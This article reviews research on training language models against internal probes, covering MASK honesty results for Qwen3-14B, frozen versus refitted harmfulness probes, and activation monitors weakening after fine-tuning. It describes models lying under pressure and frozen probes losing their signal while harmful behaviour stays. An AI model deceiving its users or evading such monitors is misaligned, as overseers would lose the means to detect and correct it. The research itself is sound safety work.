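The honesty test consisted of 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark in which a model is asked plainly what it believes and then pressured to say something else. In one question, the model acts as a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and must answer in one word whether members have targeted critics. Both the original model and a trained version answered yes when asked plainly, but only the original changed its answer to no under pressure.

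| Version of Qwen3-14B | Replies on MASK that do not contradict the stated belief | AUROC of a newly trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 0.99 |
| Trained against one linear probe per layer | 63% | 0.98 |
| Trained against 16 non-linear probes per layer | 70% | 0.99 |
| Trained against several linear probes per layer | 75% | not reported |

Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions stayed close to the original model's. The gains in honesty are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers saved the model after every step and picked the version with the best MASK score among those that had kept at least 95 per cent of their general ability. If 30 versions all had a true score of 60 per cent and their errors were independent, the best would score about 70 per cent by luck. Here every version answered the same questions, so the errors were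 not independent and the inflation should be smaller. Testing the chosen version on a second set of questions would show how much smaller.

Some of the improvement also depends on what counts as a lie. When a user asked for a social media post containing only arguments for a flat Earth, the original model wrote one. A trained version listed the arguments and rebutted them. MASK counts the original model's post as dishonest, although others would call it persuasive writing that the user requested.

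### Frozen and refitted probes

The other half of the study used the same method to reduce harmful replies, and there the researchers compared refitted probes with *frozen* ones, which they left unchanged during training. They used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. A judge model scored replies to 40 harmful requests, with higher scores for more harmful help:

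| Model and probes | Before training | Frozen probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

When the probes were frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models remained far more harmful than those trained against refitted probes. A frozen probe's score can therefore improve while the behaviour largely stays the same. Replacing the probes with newly trained ones after every step worked about as well as refitting them. The study reports frozen-probe results only for harmfulness, so it is an assumption that frozen probes would also have failed to improve honesty.

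A low harm score doesn't guarantee a sensible reply. The models trained with refitted probes almost never refused outright, and instead often gave harmless answers to a different question or produced broken text. When asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, one model wrote an introductory line and then counted upwards from 1. The researchers saw no such breakdown in the honesty experiment.

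### Whether a new probe still finds the property

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that after models were trained against refitted probes, new linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. New probes did equally well on models trained against frozen probes. Training against a frozen probe had made that probe useless without removing the information it was meant to detect.

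The honesty scores of 0.98 and 0.99 come from prompted lies of the same kind the training probes learned from. A probe can do well on these by detecting an instruction to deceive, as Kumar's probes did in Gemma. On MASK, where lies arise from pressure, a new probe scored 0.73 before training and 0.72 or 0.69 after it. Training lowered the score only slightly, but the probe was not a good lie detector on those questions even before training.

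Wehner and Fritz had earlier run a similar test on toxic language with Gemma-3-1B, a model without safety training. They had it write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment they selected the least and most toxic reply, and trained the model to prefer the former. Either a probe or an ordinary text classifier made the selection:

| What selected the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of a newly trained probe |
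|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Before training, 23 per cent of replies were toxic. Toxicity became hardest to detect in the activations when no probe was used in training, the opposite of what Goodhart's law would suggest. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model learning to prefer replies with low probe scores has to keep the features that distinguish those replies from others. Alternatively, the classifier may have removed the most blatant toxicity, leaving cases that were harder for any probe to recognise.

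A second experiment trained the model on toxic comments and penalised it directly for scoring high on frozen probes. The penalty made little difference to behaviour. With it, 35 per cent of replies were toxic, compared with 38 per cent without it. New probes scored between 0.957 and 0.973. All these results come from a single run per condition and 100 test prompts, so a gap of three percentage points is three replies.

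Both studies found that moderate training against a probe need not hide a property from new probes. Their results for frozen probes differ but do not conflict, because the studies used the probes differently in training. In the preference experiment, training used the probe only to choose which replies to reward, whereas in the harmfulness experiment it adjusted the weights directly to lower the probe's score.

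### Should developers train on internal signals?

Many safety researchers want to keep internal signals out of training, because a probe that had no part in training can provide independent evidence about whether the training worked. Teachers test pupils on questions they haven't practised for the same reason.

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) holds that training language models on such signals in any straightforward way is almost certainly a bad idea. He allows an exception if researchers understand models well enough to detect any bad thought, which he considers unlikely. He also thinks a different design might work, in which the signal changes what a system wants but can't directly change the beliefs it measures. He models this on human compassion, in which merely believing that a distant friend is suffering makes us feel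 bad. Even then, he adds, if the system happened on a deceptive plan that didn't trigger the probe, training would reward it for repeating the plan.

Training pressure can also be accidental. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily apply it to properties they meant to hold out of training, and that their evaluations may then badly mislead them.

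On the other side, *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review from July 2026, argues that blanket objections to this kind of training are overblown, though it takes the risk of concealment seriously. Goodfire, which sells interpretability, argues in *Intentional design* that developers now train models by expensive guesswork and that interpretability is the remedy. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found lie detectors safest in training when they catch over 90 per cent of lies, the model stays close to an honest original, and developers keep other monitors in reserve.

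The case for a complete ban on training against probes would be weaker if a model trained this way became more honest on unrelated tests and a detector not used in training could still catch its remaining lies. The Qwen3-14B experiment gives some evidence that honesty improves, but much weaker evidence that the remaining lies can still be detected, because the new probes learned from the same kind of data as the probes used to train the model. An activation verbaliser, or a probe trained on other kinds of lie, would be a more independent check.

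The case for using internal signals would be weaker if a model passed both the refitted probes and new ones but still lied when checked against known facts. Neither study found this, but 30 steps of 16 prompts apply very little pressure compared with the training of a commercial model. Some later layers did become harder to read when the researchers trained new harmfulness probes from scratch after every step. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a more serious loss with an objective that pulled activations towards their own reconstruction. New probes lost accuracy too, so the information had gone. The result shows that a developer can't count on retraining a probe to recover what an earlier one could detect, although that objective was not meant to suppress bad behaviour.

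Refitting the probe during training is therefore both more effective and riskier than keeping it frozen. A frozen probe gives the model one fixed target, while repeated refitting trains against whatever a new probe could find. The experiments so far show that training against a probe doesn't always destroy the signal, but they don't show that the signal remains independent evidence. A developer who trains on one internal signal still needs another that was kept out of training.

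### Old probes after ordinary fine-tuning

Developers also update models for reasons unrelated to any probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) examines how these updates affect existing probes. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to tell whether a request that sounds unsafe really is. The probes were then applied unchanged after 12 kinds of update, for a total of 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

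Some of the updates were *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves compute by training only small additions to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

| Update | Probes that lost at least 0.05 AUROC | Probes left below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

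The damage varied with the property the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57 per cent of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 8 per cent of those for unsafe requests. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014, but at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the share of cases they detected fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Small updates to a model can make a probe less effective. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples of refusals lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps.

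Other probes still work after much larger changes to the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes from four base models transferred, without retraining, to chat and reasoning models built from them. Where a probe reads may explain part of the difference. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship moved between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read the text itself. At the position where the answer begins, even new probes trained on the post-trained model often did worse than those trained on the base model. Duan's main probes read the end of the prompt, just before the answer. In a smaller check, probes that read the reply lost more (0.082 compared with 0.030). Lie detectors usually read replies, so they may also lose more, although he didn't test any.

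In most of Duan's cases, the information was still in the activations, and retraining a probe recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. The old probe can also be repaired without labels by running the same texts through the old and new models, fitting a matrix A that maps the new activations h to approximations of the old ones, and applying the old probe to Ah. In one test, this repaired all 111 damaged probes. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70.

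Such a repair could partly hide a real change in what the model represents, because the matrix makes new activations resemble old ones. In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing models, for example, what the models said about modern truths agreed more with newly trained probes than with the original one.
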